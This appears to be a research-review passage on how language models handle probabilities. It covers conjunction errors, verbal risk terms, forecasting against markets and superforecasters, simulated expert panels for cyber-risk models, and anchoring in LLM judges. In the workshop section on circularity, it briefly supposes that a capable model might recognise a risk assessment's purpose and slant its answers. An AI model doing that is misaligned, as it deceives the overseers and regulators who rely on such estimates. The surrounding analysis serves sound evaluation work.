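The last result partly reflects the procedure. The researchers let GPT-5 see its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When the model was asked about the second candidate, it could subtract its answer for the first from 100. A stricter test would ask the two questions in separate conversations. GPT-5 also had to give its first impression and pretend it didn't know who had won, so its forecasts for a future election may differ.

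Many of GPT-5's conjunction errors could come from small random variations in its answers. Suppose a model believes that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning one state and a 69% chance of winning both that state and a much safer one. If each answer varies with a standard deviation of 2 points, the model will rate the combination as more likely about 36% of the time, even though its beliefs are coherent. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains biases in people's judgements with this kind of noise. It also points out that most conjunctions do not produce the fallacy, and that the Linda problem was designed to produce it. The comparison between GPT-5 and people is fair because both answered the same questions, but the 18.8% rate does not apply to other questions.

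GPT-5 also rated "A or B" below A or B alone in 18.7% of judgements, and the simulated participants who made more of one error made more of the other (a correlation of 0.97). Imannezhad and colleagues suggest a single mechanism behind both. Simple arithmetic may be enough. The and/or rule can be rearranged as

P(A and B) − P(B) = P(A) − P(A or B).

If a model's answers obey this rule and it gives "A and B" a higher probability than B, it must give "A or B" a lower probability than A by the same amount.

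Jhang wrote 20 character sketches in the style of the Linda problem to test newer models. One describes Tomasz, a keen hiker who records every bird species he sees. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 2% chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club, which Jhang compared with the chance it gave that he drives a truck at all. Relative to the single statements, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rated the combinations between 2.3 and 3.4 points higher when the questions came in separate conversations rather than together. A model given the questions together can make its answers match, so this format makes it look more coherent than it would be in normal use.

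Even in separate conversations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on high effort rated the combinations lower on average, as they should. These averages do not show how often the models break the rule on individual questions.

As with the disease problem, a model that answers the famous version of a question correctly may get an altered version wrong. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev on a question about a person's occupation and membership of an activist group. Jev answered the original correctly all 500 times, but answered an edited version with the same logic incorrectly all 500 times. This compares only one original with one edit, so edits may not usually have this effect.

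### Words in place of numbers

Models often express risk in words such as "unlikely". In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to convert eleven such expressions into percentages, then compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but usually gave them somewhat higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Some people took "possible" to mean almost zero and others about 50%.

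As a result, someone who reads that an outage is "unlikely" may imagine a lower risk than the model would state as a number. The shift seemed about two points larger for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but the evidence for that difference was weak.

The negation check also applies to words. If "likely" and "unlikely" were exact opposites, their percentages would add up to 100. They fell short by 4 points for the models and 15 for people. "Probable" and "improbable" fell short by 9 points for the models and 16 for people. On this measure, the models are more coherent than people.

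Another test checked whether each model interprets probability words the same way it uses them. The researchers gave the model a percentage and asked for a word to express it, then gave it that word in a separate query and asked for a percentage. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by 4.5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6. GPT-5.4 nano missed by 27, slightly worse than if it had answered 50% every time.

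An error of 4.5 points is small if the original number was 40%. But if the company's model describes a 0.5% chance of an outage as "very unlikely" and later converts that phrase into 5%, the same 4.5-point error makes the estimate ten times too high. The list has no expression between "impossible" and "very unlikely", although most of the differences that matter for rare risks fall in that range. A company that passes estimates from one model to another should therefore pass them as numbers rather than words.

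### Why coherent answers can still be wrong

Imannezhad and colleagues use a weather example to distinguish coherence from accuracy. A forecast of a 10% chance of rain in London in December is badly misleading, but it would still pass the negation check if the same forecaster gave a 90% chance of no rain.

The checks can miss anchoring and availability in the same way. Suppose the true chance of an outage is 5%, and the 80% in the staff newsletter raises the model's estimate to 12%. If the model also gives an 88% chance of uninterrupted service, the two add up to 100% and it passes the check. Another model that answers 4% and 94% fails by 2 points, although both answers are within a point of the truth, so using the check to choose between the models would select the less accurate one.

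If related answers fail a consistency check, at least one of them is wrong. Passing proves very little, because a bias can shift all the answers together. To find such a bias, the company has to compare forecasts made with and without the suspect number or article, or wait for the outcomes.

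## Should a forecasting model be shown the market price or the crowd's estimate?

The price on a prediction market is an informative anchor. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract on a ceasefire holding until March costs 20 cents, the traders as a group put the chance at about 20%. They have money at stake, so an aid agency's model that had estimated 50% should probably lower its estimate substantially.

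If the model lowers its estimate to 20%, however, the agency has paid for a number it could have read off a website. The agency also can't tell whether the model has any information about the war. Hiding the price would show the model's own estimate, but the forecast might be worse.

### How models compare with expert forecasters

The main comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, which releases 500 new questions every two weeks. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half ask about published statistics such as share prices. The human benchmark is a group of superforecasters, who have an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable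 from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first named AI system to rank above them on market questions. The institute's earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, had extrapolated that overall parity would come slightly later, in November 2026.

The human side of the comparison comes from 39 superforecasters who answered once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have resolved. Current systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's own Brier score. By that measure the superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022, and chance could easily explain the difference between them. *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human score does not change.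 The institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

The best human forecasters on Metaculus probably still led the best AI systems in mid-2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* put top professional forecasters at 36 points and the best AI systems at about 31, a figure extrapolated from the scores of simpler bots. It projected parity in about six months.

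The investment firm Bridgewater made an earlier claim of parity. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.108 for its system and 0.111 for superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, notes that the test questions had already resolved, so some outcomes could have leaked into the search results. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of the results leaked an outcome, and found that removing the suspect forecasts barely changed the score.

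### Copied prices in the comparison

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons between models and human crowds can be circular, because a model that can find the crowd's forecast can match the crowd by repeating it. The forecast may be in the prompt, a search result or the training text. For example, people on one site had been placing and explaining bets since May 2023 on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

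ForecastBench shows the market price to both people and models. One superforecaster wrote that the current market price of 36% seemed about right. In its reply, Good Judgment also pointed to a model whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. That correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem, because half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, which makes a high correlation easy to reach. If prices vary with a standard deviation of 35 points, a correlation of 0.994 still allows typical differences of about 4 points, which is small when the price is 50% but very large when it is 1%.

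Paleka and colleagues propose measuring a forecaster's edge over the crowd instead. Every forecaster can then see the price, because copying it gives no edge. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) applied this idea to 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for multiple tests.

The count of 442 is somewhat unfair to the forecasters. The test compares their forecasts with the price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes this as the price they were shown. The prompts contained a price from ten days earlier, which was less accurate (a Brier score of 0.084 instead of 0.077). Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the public leaderboard did no better than a program that copied it.

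Cassi's system and the superforecasters come closest to a proven edge, and each passes the test when considered alone. Dominus argues that considering them alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument works for the superforecasters, who were always the human benchmark, but is weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it had scored so well, largely on the same kind of evidence.

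### How good is the price by itself?

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested a forecasting system on 200 market questions from October and November 2025. The system searches the web, keeps a running summary of the evidence and has the market price in its prompt from the start. Murphy reports results on the Brier Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average Brier score).

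Murphy's full system scored 83.8 and repeating the market price scored 81.5, on a scale where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from the November questions. On the October questions, the system scored 0.1 points below the market price.

The table shows these results beside those of Dominus and of Alur and colleagues, converted to the same index. The three studies used different questions, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

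| System | Without price | With price | Price alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models (Dominus) | 51.5 | 68.1 | 70.9 |
| AIA Forecaster, no search (Alur and colleagues) | 65.9 | 67.9 | 69.0 |
| AIA Forecaster, with search (Alur and colleagues) | 70.8 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with search, no running summary (Murphy) | – | 78.9 | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.4 with search, no running summary (Murphy) | – | 80.4 | 81.5 |
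| Murphy's full system, Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 83.8 | 81.5 |

Showing the models the price improved their forecasts in every direct comparison. But four of the six systems shown the price scored worse than the price itself, so most of their departures from it must have been unjustified.

Hedging is a likely cause. Alur and colleagues found that models pull their forecasts towards 50%, even when the outcome is nearly certain. If the price is 3% and correct, a model that hedges by answering 10% adds 0.005 to its average Brier score. A model can make this mistake often on a benchmark where half the prices are close to 0% or 100%.

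### Measuring what a model adds

A model can be less accurate than the market and still be useful, provided it is wrong about different things. Alur and colleagues tested for this with a regression that looks for the best mixture of the two:

combined forecast = w × model's forecast + (1 − w) × market price.

The weight w must lie between 0 and 1, and the regression picks the value that gives the lowest Brier score. Leaving those limits aside, the solution is

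w = average of (model − price) × (outcome − price) ÷ average of (model − price)².

When the model and the market differ, w measures how far the outcomes tend to fall from the price towards the model's forecast, as a fraction of the gap. Suppose the model is 30 points above the price on a large group of questions. If those events happen as often as the price implied, w is 0. If they happen 10 points more often, w is a third, and if they happen 30 points more often, it is 1. If a model copies every price, w can't be calculated because there are no disagreements to measure.

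When the model's forecast was combined with the market price, the model's weight was 0.87 on 76 market questions from ForecastBench and 0.33 on a harder set from a busy prediction market. On the harder set, the combination had a Brier score of 0.106, better than the market's 0.111 and the model's 0.126. The model therefore had some information that was missing from the price.

The 0.87 is much weaker evidence of independent judgement. The model's Brier score in that regression was 0.075, which matches the version of the system that was given the market price (the version without it scored 0.085), so much of the weight may reflect the price. The estimate is also imprecise because there were so few questions, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.00. The interval for the busy market is narrower, from 0.12 to 0.47, although its 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each at five dates.

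Most of what a model adds to the market price seems to come from searching for news, though badly chosen articles can mislead it. In a live test on 64 markets, with prices hidden, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without (lower is better), while the market scored 0.111. The sample is too small to rank the system against the market, but the effect of search is clear. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude models only the question. The models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, slightly better than the 0.216 for answering every question with the overall frequency of "yes".

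### When forecasts only look more professional

For company earnings, a similar anchor is the consensus, the average of professional analysts' forecasts. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, had 13 open models read US companies' quarterly reports and forecast the next quarter's earnings per share. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems.

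The prompt included the analysts' consensus in both conditions of the experiment. In the first, the models gave a forecast directly. In the second, they gave only an adjustment to the consensus, and the prompt told them to keep the adjustment near zero unless the report contained strong evidence. The second condition raised the share of forecasts inside the range of the analysts' own forecasts from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also increased the average error against the earnings the companies later reported.

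Anyone who judged the models by their resemblance to professionals would have chosen the less accurate method. It is hard to say how much less accurate, because Wang and colleagues report that the average error rose by 10.8 but do not state the unit. If the unit is dollars per share, the adjustments can't explain the increase, because the prompt limited them to 3 in either direction. The consensus itself would then have to be very wrong for some companies, perhaps because of errors in the data, and a model allowed to adjust it only slightly could not correct it.

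Comparisons with individual analysts also suggest that a minority of bad cases drove the increase. The share of forecasts that beat the median analyst rose by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points, but the share that beat the best analyst fell by 7.4 points. That drop makes sense if the models stayed near the consensus when there was reason in the report to move away from it.

### Forecast first, or show the price first?

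The aid agency can put the 20% price in the prompt and use the model's answer, or it can ask for a forecast without the price and then combine the forecast and the price by a fixed rule. If the rule gives the model's 50% forecast a weight of one third, the result is 0.33 × 50% + 0.67 × 20%, or about 30%.

Having the model forecast first works only if the price stays hidden from it. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction markets from their system's search, but a news article can still quote the odds. If the model has seen the price and already lowered its forecast from 50% to 30%, combining that forecast with the price by the same rule lowers it to 23%, because the price is counted twice.

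The rule for combining the market price with the model's estimate must also specify whether to average probabilities or log odds. Suppose the price of a rare event is 0.5% and the model's estimate is 5%. Giving the model a weight of a third yields 2% if the probabilities are averaged, but 1.1% if the log odds are. Choosing the weight to minimise the Brier score does little to settle which is right, because errors this small barely affect that score. An agency that cares about rare events should fit and check the rule on them.

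Murphy describes a rule that adapts to each question. It runs the model several times and moves the average towards the price when the answers disagree. In log odds, the weight on the model is

K × t² ÷ (K × t² + s²),

where K is the number of runs, s² is the variance of their answers and t² is the variance expected between a good forecast and the price. With five runs and a t² of 0.25, the model gets a weight of 0.83 if s² is 0.25, but only 0.33 if s² is 2.5. The formula treats the runs as independent. Five runs that share one mistaken assumption will agree closely, and the rule will trust them. When Murphy tuned a simpler version on ForecastBench, the best setting was no movement towards the price at all. Those runs had already seen the price, however, so this was not a test of forecasting first.

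Alur and colleagues' results don't show whether it is more accurate to give the model the price or to combine the price with its forecast afterwards, because their ForecastBench combination also used forecasts made with access to the price. A fair test would use the same questions to compare forecasts made with the price against forecasts made without it and combined with it afterwards.

Until someone runs that test, the choice depends on what the forecast is for. Showing the price from the start is reasonable when the agency only wants the best available number, the market is active and the price is current. This approach doesn't require past forecasts to estimate a weight. A large gap between the price and the model's initial estimate can also prompt a useful second search, for example to check whether the model has misread the question.

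Forecasting before seeing the price is better when the agency wants to know whether the model adds anything, or when few people trade in the market and the price may be stale. It is also better when several models' forecasts will be averaged, since a shared price can give them all the same error. The payments company has an even stronger reason to hide prices during testing, because no market trades on its outages. It needs to know how well the model forecasts without a price, and good scores on questions that included one would be very weak evidence of that.

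The agency can also have the model forecast a sample of questions both with and without the price, and calculate how much weight it gives the price, as with any other anchor. If the forecast moves from 50% to 30% when the price is 20%, the price has a weight of 0.67. The right value is one minus the model's own weight in the regression, provided that the regression used forecasts made without the price. A model whose own weight is a third should therefore move about two-thirds of the way to the price. If it gave the price a weight of 0.95, it would be discarding useful information of its own, and if it gave the price a weight of 0.2, it would be largely ignoring the market.

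## What happens when models supply the probabilities in a risk model?

A forecast answers one question. A quantitative risk model combines the answers to many questions into a single figure, such as the damage that ransomware will do in a year. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk as the frequency of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm from each success. For cyberattacks they split the frequency in two, which gives

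expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose ten criminal groups each attack 200 companies a year, 5% of the attacks succeed and each success costs the victim $500,000. Multiplying these numbers gives an expected damage of $50 million a year. The chance of success is usually also a product, because an attack has several steps and fails if any step fails. If the attackers get into the network half the time, take control of it in 40% of those cases and then encrypt the files in 25% of those, the attack succeeds 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25).

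Public data rarely contain these numbers, because criminals don't report failed attacks and victims often hide their losses. Analysts therefore ask specialists, which is slow. A ransomware model with ten factors and five levels of AI capability requires 50 estimates from each specialist, each with a range and a written reason, and usually a second round after discussion. When the research organisation SaferAI built nine such models, it needed thousands of estimates. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For most of the work, it used simulated experts, language models prompted to answer as specialists.

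### Five personas and nine specialists

The nine risk models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cover attacks from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each factor in a model, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) first estimated a baseline, its value if attackers had no useful AI, and then asked how far AI would change it. They used the hardest task an AI could solve in Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) or BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities) as evidence of its abilities. A typical question was how likely attackers would be to complete one step of an attack with an AI that could solve a particular puzzle and all the easier ones.

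The simulated experts were five personas with different backgrounds, all run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Each prompt contained a persona, the baseline and the task, and led the model through several reasoning steps to a best guess and a range. The researchers used one round of estimates because a second did not noticeably improve the results.

The nine human experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The model's probability estimates for that scenario were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were often lower than the experts', by up to 70%. The five personas agreed with each other more than the nine experts did. The experts became less certain as the hypothetical AI became more capable, but the model's uncertainty showed no such pattern.

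The model's risk estimates did not always rise with the difficulty of the task. This is incoherent, because the prompt said the AI could also solve every easier task, so solving a harder one can only add to its abilities. Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have judged how relevant each task was to the attack, or that the difficulty ranking was wrong. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which makes it easier to give estimates that rise with difficulty.

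In two of the other scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the model's estimates implied that current AI *reduces* the risk. The model's written reasons mention that unreliable AI tools could get in the way of skilled attackers. But some of the drop came from the ranges. For quantities, the study uses a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × best guess + highest value) ÷ 6.

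Suppose the baseline estimate for the number of attackers has a best guess of 10 and limits of 2 and 100, which gives a mean of 23.7. If a persona raises the best guess to 12 but narrows the limits to 8 and 20, the mean falls by almost half, to 12.7. Murray and colleagues found that the language model often replaced wide, lopsided baseline ranges with narrow, symmetrical ones. Narrow ranges may also explain part of the gap in total risk between the language model's estimates and the human experts', since the human distribution had a long upper tail.

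### Why were the estimates of quantities lower?

Anchoring is one obvious explanation for the model's lower estimates, because the prompt shows the model the baseline before it estimates. A model that has read that ten groups attack small companies might answer 15 when it would otherwise have answered 30. The model is right to start from the baseline, which is informative, and the bias would be adjusting too little from it. The model might instead tend to avoid large numbers in general. Or the human estimates might be too high, perhaps because specialists who investigate successful attacks can easily picture them.

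A second study, *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), helps to compare these explanations. It reran the ransomware scenario with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, using five personas for each model. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and then revise. The table shows the median estimates after revision for an AI that can solve the hardest task. The last column is the product of the other two.

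| Panel | Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Nine human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 |
| GPT-5.1 | 27 | 310 | 8,370 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 175 | 900 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's estimates are somewhat below those of the human experts and Opus 4.1's are far above them, although both models saw the same baselines. So neither a pull towards the baseline nor general caution can be a fixed property of language models. Either could still explain Sonnet 4.5's low estimates, but that model had a different prompt and did not see the other personas' answers.

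It is equally uncertain whether the human experts overestimated. Their mean estimate of the number of attackers at this level was 52 in the first round, while their median after discussion was 30. A few very high estimates probably explain much of that difference, and they matter because Murray's totals are based on means. But the experts who gave them may be right, since a new tool can attract many new criminals. Nobody knows the true number, so the gap between human and model estimates can't by itself show which are wrong.

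Lorenz and Fritz also found that a misread question can be mistaken for a bias. According to the briefing for one question, 30% of ransomware victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five personas on each model started from $165,000, which is 30% of $550,000, because they took the question to include victims who pay nothing. When the researchers reworded it to ask only about victims who pay, every persona's estimate for the least capable AI was within 6% of $550,000. The misreading produces a figure 70% too low, which matches the largest gap in Murray's study. That may be a coincidence, but it is a good reason to check a question's wording before blaming the model's judgement.

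Neither study varied the baseline on its own, so anchoring is still only a hypothesis. The usual anchoring index would not settle the question, because it can count correct answers as strong anchoring. For example, a model that expects AI to double the number of attackers should answer 20 if the baseline is 10 and 40 if it is 20. A better test would use two sets of conversations. In one, the model would read the baseline of 10 and estimate the number of attackers. In the other, it would read the same description without the figure and estimate the factor by which AI would multiply the number of attackers. If it answers 15 in the first and "three times as many" in the second, which would mean 30 attackers, the baseline is probably holding its estimate down. Researchers could give human specialists the same test.

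### How errors multiply

A modest bias in each factor can become a large error in the total. If all four factors in the $50 million example are 30% too high, the estimate is too high by a factor of 1.3⁴, or about 2.9, and comes out at $143 million.

Independent errors partly cancel. Suppose each of four factors is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of 1.3. Of the 16 equally likely combinations, six give exactly the right total, eight are off by a factor of 1.7, and only two are off by a factor of 2.9. A bias is dangerous in a risk model because it pushes the factors in the same direction.

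Errors also multiply across the steps of an attack. If a model overestimates the chance of each of six steps by 5%, its estimate of the overall chance of success will be 34% too high. Underestimates multiply in the same way. A model whose figures for attackers, attempts and damage are each half the specialists' figures will estimate an eighth of the risk, even if it agrees with them on every probability. This could explain why the estimates in Murray's study agreed closely on probabilities but sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten on the increase in total risk.

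Murray and colleagues calculate the total by simulation. They pick one expert at random, draw a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiply the values, and repeat this many times. Each total uses only one expert's estimates, so a pessimist's high values are multiplied together instead of being mixed with other experts' lower ones. The spread of the totals therefore reflects how much the experts disagree, but it can't reflect an error they all share.

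The factors may also be linked in the real world. If AI makes attacks more profitable, more criminals will join in, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. Most risk models ignore such links, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts. One reason is that the number of possible links grows quickly. Five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45, and each pair would need its own estimate.

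In the online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's shorter account of its work, a critic argued that asking specialists directly for the total damage would be more accurate, since they could then take these effects into account. The critic added that agreement on narrow questions can hide disagreement about how to combine the answers. SaferAI replied that specialists find narrow questions easier, and that each of them imagines a different scenario when asked a broad one. It accepted that multiplying the answers might cancel out any benefit of asking narrow questions, and said it had lacked the resources for a comparison with human experts.

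The comparison would take very little effort with simulated experts. If a model's separate answers multiply to $20 million but it directly estimates the total at $100 million, at least one of those figures is wrong. The mismatch would not show which, but it would give the analyst a reason to look for a missing link or a factor that is too low.

### When five personas amount to one expert

Analysts use several experts so that individual errors cancel, but that only works if the experts make different errors. For an average of several estimates,

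squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average.

Suppose the true chance that a step succeeds is 50%, and a panel of three personas all estimate 30%. Their average is off by 20 points. A second panel estimates 30%, 30% and 70%. Each member is also off by 20 points, but the average is 43%, which is off by only 7. An analyst who doesn't know the true chance would probably trust the first panel more, because its members agree.

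In Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the ransomware study, estimates varied less between personas than between models. In the first round, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas read a summary of the group's answers, which contained no new evidence about ransomware, the differences between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the differences between models were still 4.4. In another test, replacing the five specialists with five identical "superforecaster" personas changed the panel's average by only 2 to 3 points.

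This convergence can remove the right answer. On the ransom question, one Opus 4.1 persona interpreted the question as the human experts did and estimated $575,000. After it was shown the panel's mean of $254,000, it described itself as an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000. The corresponding GPT-5.1 persona kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had mixed up two quantities. People also move towards the group in Delphi studies, but the human experts in this study converged less than the models did.

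Using different models helps more. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested every way of dividing five forecasts among five models, with at most three from any one model, on 113 questions from a 2025 forecasting tournament. The best panel took two forecasts from a version of gpt-oss-120b trained for forecasting, and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but leaving it out lowered the panel's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other.

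The exact composition of that panel is not a reliable guide for other tasks. Aitchison and colleagues chose the best panel and scored it on the same 113 questions, and they give no margins of error. The general point rests on firmer ground, because it follows from the arithmetic of averages. If k estimates are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, they are worth

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

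independent estimates. Five estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2, and no number of further ones with the same correlation would raise that above 1.25. At a correlation of 0.3, five are worth 2.3. (Spiro's figure of 0.77 for the errors of three older models would be too pessimistic here, since the shared outcomes inflated it.)

Disagreement between models helps show how uncertain an estimate is, even when their average is not useful. The mean of the two models' attack counts in the table is about 83,000 a year, ten times GPT-5.1's figure and half of Opus 4.1's, and neither panel's reasoning supports it. A reader would learn much more about the uncertainty from seeing both counts than from the mean. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread in the first round and the gap between models, rather than by how closely a panel agrees at the end.

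### Tests against known answers

Estimates of how many criminals would use a future AI can't yet be checked, so researchers test simulated experts on related questions with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz gave their panels the scores of various AI systems on three sets of hacking tasks, left out one score and asked for an estimate of it. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while guessing the mean of the remaining scores missed by 12 to 20 points. The panels did much worse when the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the tests, so they were using the evidence in the prompt. They were also not simply recalling published results, since the two models missed by 19 and 13 points when asked for the scores on one of the tests from memory.

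These results are good evidence that the models can judge how one AI system's abilities compare with those of others. They are weaker evidence that the models can estimate the number of attackers or the size of a ransom, where the estimates diverged most. A test score lies between 0% and 100% and the prompt contained many similar scores, whereas a count has no upper limit and the risk analyst has few comparable cases. The panels' ranges were also too narrow to rely on, since they contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

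The human benchmark is also uncertain. In an earlier study of how AI might help people write malware, two panels of human experts differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5.0 points. A simulated expert that matches one panel may therefore be far from another, so close agreement with human experts is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems.

### What the workshop recommends

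Some participants in the 2026 workshop doubted that simulated experts were ready for use, but interest in testing them was strong because few people understand both AI and a field such as cybersecurity. Jackson and colleagues conclude that the estimates should come from a structured procedure like the one for human experts, with people overseeing it. In their research agenda, they prioritize comparing language models over comparing prompts, which fits the finding that the choice of model matters more than the persona.

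They also recommend building several risk models with different assumptions. If two models disagree about the total damage but rank the same countermeasures highest, the ranking may be sound enough to act on. Developers should disclose the assumptions and evidence behind their estimates, and independent organisations should check them. Experiments can test individual factors even when nobody can test the whole model. For example, researchers can measure how much an AI's help improves novice hackers' performance on a challenge, then compare the result with the figure in the risk model.

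One cybersecurity expert checked all the values from Murray's simulated experts for implausible figures. Seeing the figures first may anchor a reviewer, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the experts who reviewed their baselines. Reviewers could avoid anchoring by writing down their own estimates for a sample of factors before they see the model's.

Jackson and colleagues also raise a problem they call circularity. The model that estimates the danger of advanced AI is itself an advanced AI, built in much the same way as the systems under assessment. It may share their blind spots, and a more capable model might recognise the purpose of the exercise and slant its answers. Using models from several developers reduces the problem of shared blind spots but may not prevent slanted answers. Only outside evidence, such as incident records or experiments with people, can show whether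 all the models are wrong.

### The case for using them anyway

The strongest argument for simulated experts is that without them there is often no estimate at all. Lorenz and Fritz's rerun of the ransomware study took about 11 minutes per model and cost $11 with GPT-5.1 and $76 with Opus 4.1, while a human panel takes weeks or months. An analyst can therefore repeat the exercise whenever a new AI system appears, or remove a piece of evidence to see whether it mattered. The researchers also found the ransom error because they could read the models' reasoning and then ask again.

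Risk estimates can be wrong in absolute terms and still be useful for comparison. If a model underestimates two kinds of attack by the same factor of three, it still ranks them correctly. Murray and colleagues therefore suggest using their results to set priorities and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. But the ranking is reliable only if the error is similar in every scenario, and they compared the model with human experts in just one. Narrow ranges helped push the risk below its baseline in two scenarios, which suggests that the error varies.

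These estimates are riskiest when used to enforce legal or safety limits. Suppose a regulator forbids the release of any AI expected to cause more than $1 billion of damage a year, and the true figure for a new system is $1.4 billion. If a simulated panel underestimates each of the four factors 1.3-fold, their product will be $490 million and the system will pass. The personas' close agreement would make the result look dependable.

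A safer use of models' estimates is to choose which factors to ask a specialist about. At the highest level of AI capability, GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 differed by a factor of 6.5 on the number of attackers and 2.9 on the attempts per attacker. A company that has only one afternoon with a specialist should spend it on the number of attackers. It should also ask about a few factors on which the models agree, because comparing the models would not reveal an error they share.

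## Can an earlier score or alert sway a model that sorts cases or assesses safety?

People usually read a risk model's output before anyone acts on it, but when a language model sorts security alerts or patients, its output may determine whether a person reads the case at all. A model that scores or classifies text in this way is called a model judge. Its input often includes an earlier verdict on the case, such as a scanner's severity label, a score from a previous round or a reviewer's note.

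*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes such a system for security alerts. One model investigates an alert and classifies it, another challenges the classification, and a judge reads both along with the evidence. The system sends alerts that the judge classifies as true positives to an analyst and closes those it classifies as false positives, which a person may never see. The judge is instructed to base its confidence on the evidence rather than on how persuasive the arguments are, but it still reads the first model's classification before giving its own.

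An earlier verdict is often real evidence. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* notes that a triage label or a colleague's first impression can influence a clinician's later diagnosis too much, but that a well-founded base rate can improve the diagnosis. An organisation is mistaken if it counts a second verdict that was influenced by the first as an independent check.

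### Earlier scores and eight judges

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this on 20 texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. GPT-5.2 wrote the texts, and the researchers kept those of medium to good quality. Eight judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark.

The judges saw the text in three conditions. The first gave only the task, the text and the scoring rules. The second added a note that the text was a revision. The third also gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew the earlier score at random from 0 to just under 4, so it contained no information about the text, but they did not tell the judges this. They made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 gave a valid score.

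The table compares the third condition with the first. The standardised effect is the size of the change in score, whether up or down, divided by the typical spread of scores.

| Judge | Change in score | Standardised effect | Change in share passing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | 0.71 | −3.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | 0.67 | −14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | 0.51 | −8.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | 0.44 | −22.3 |
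| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | 0.25 | −4.4 |
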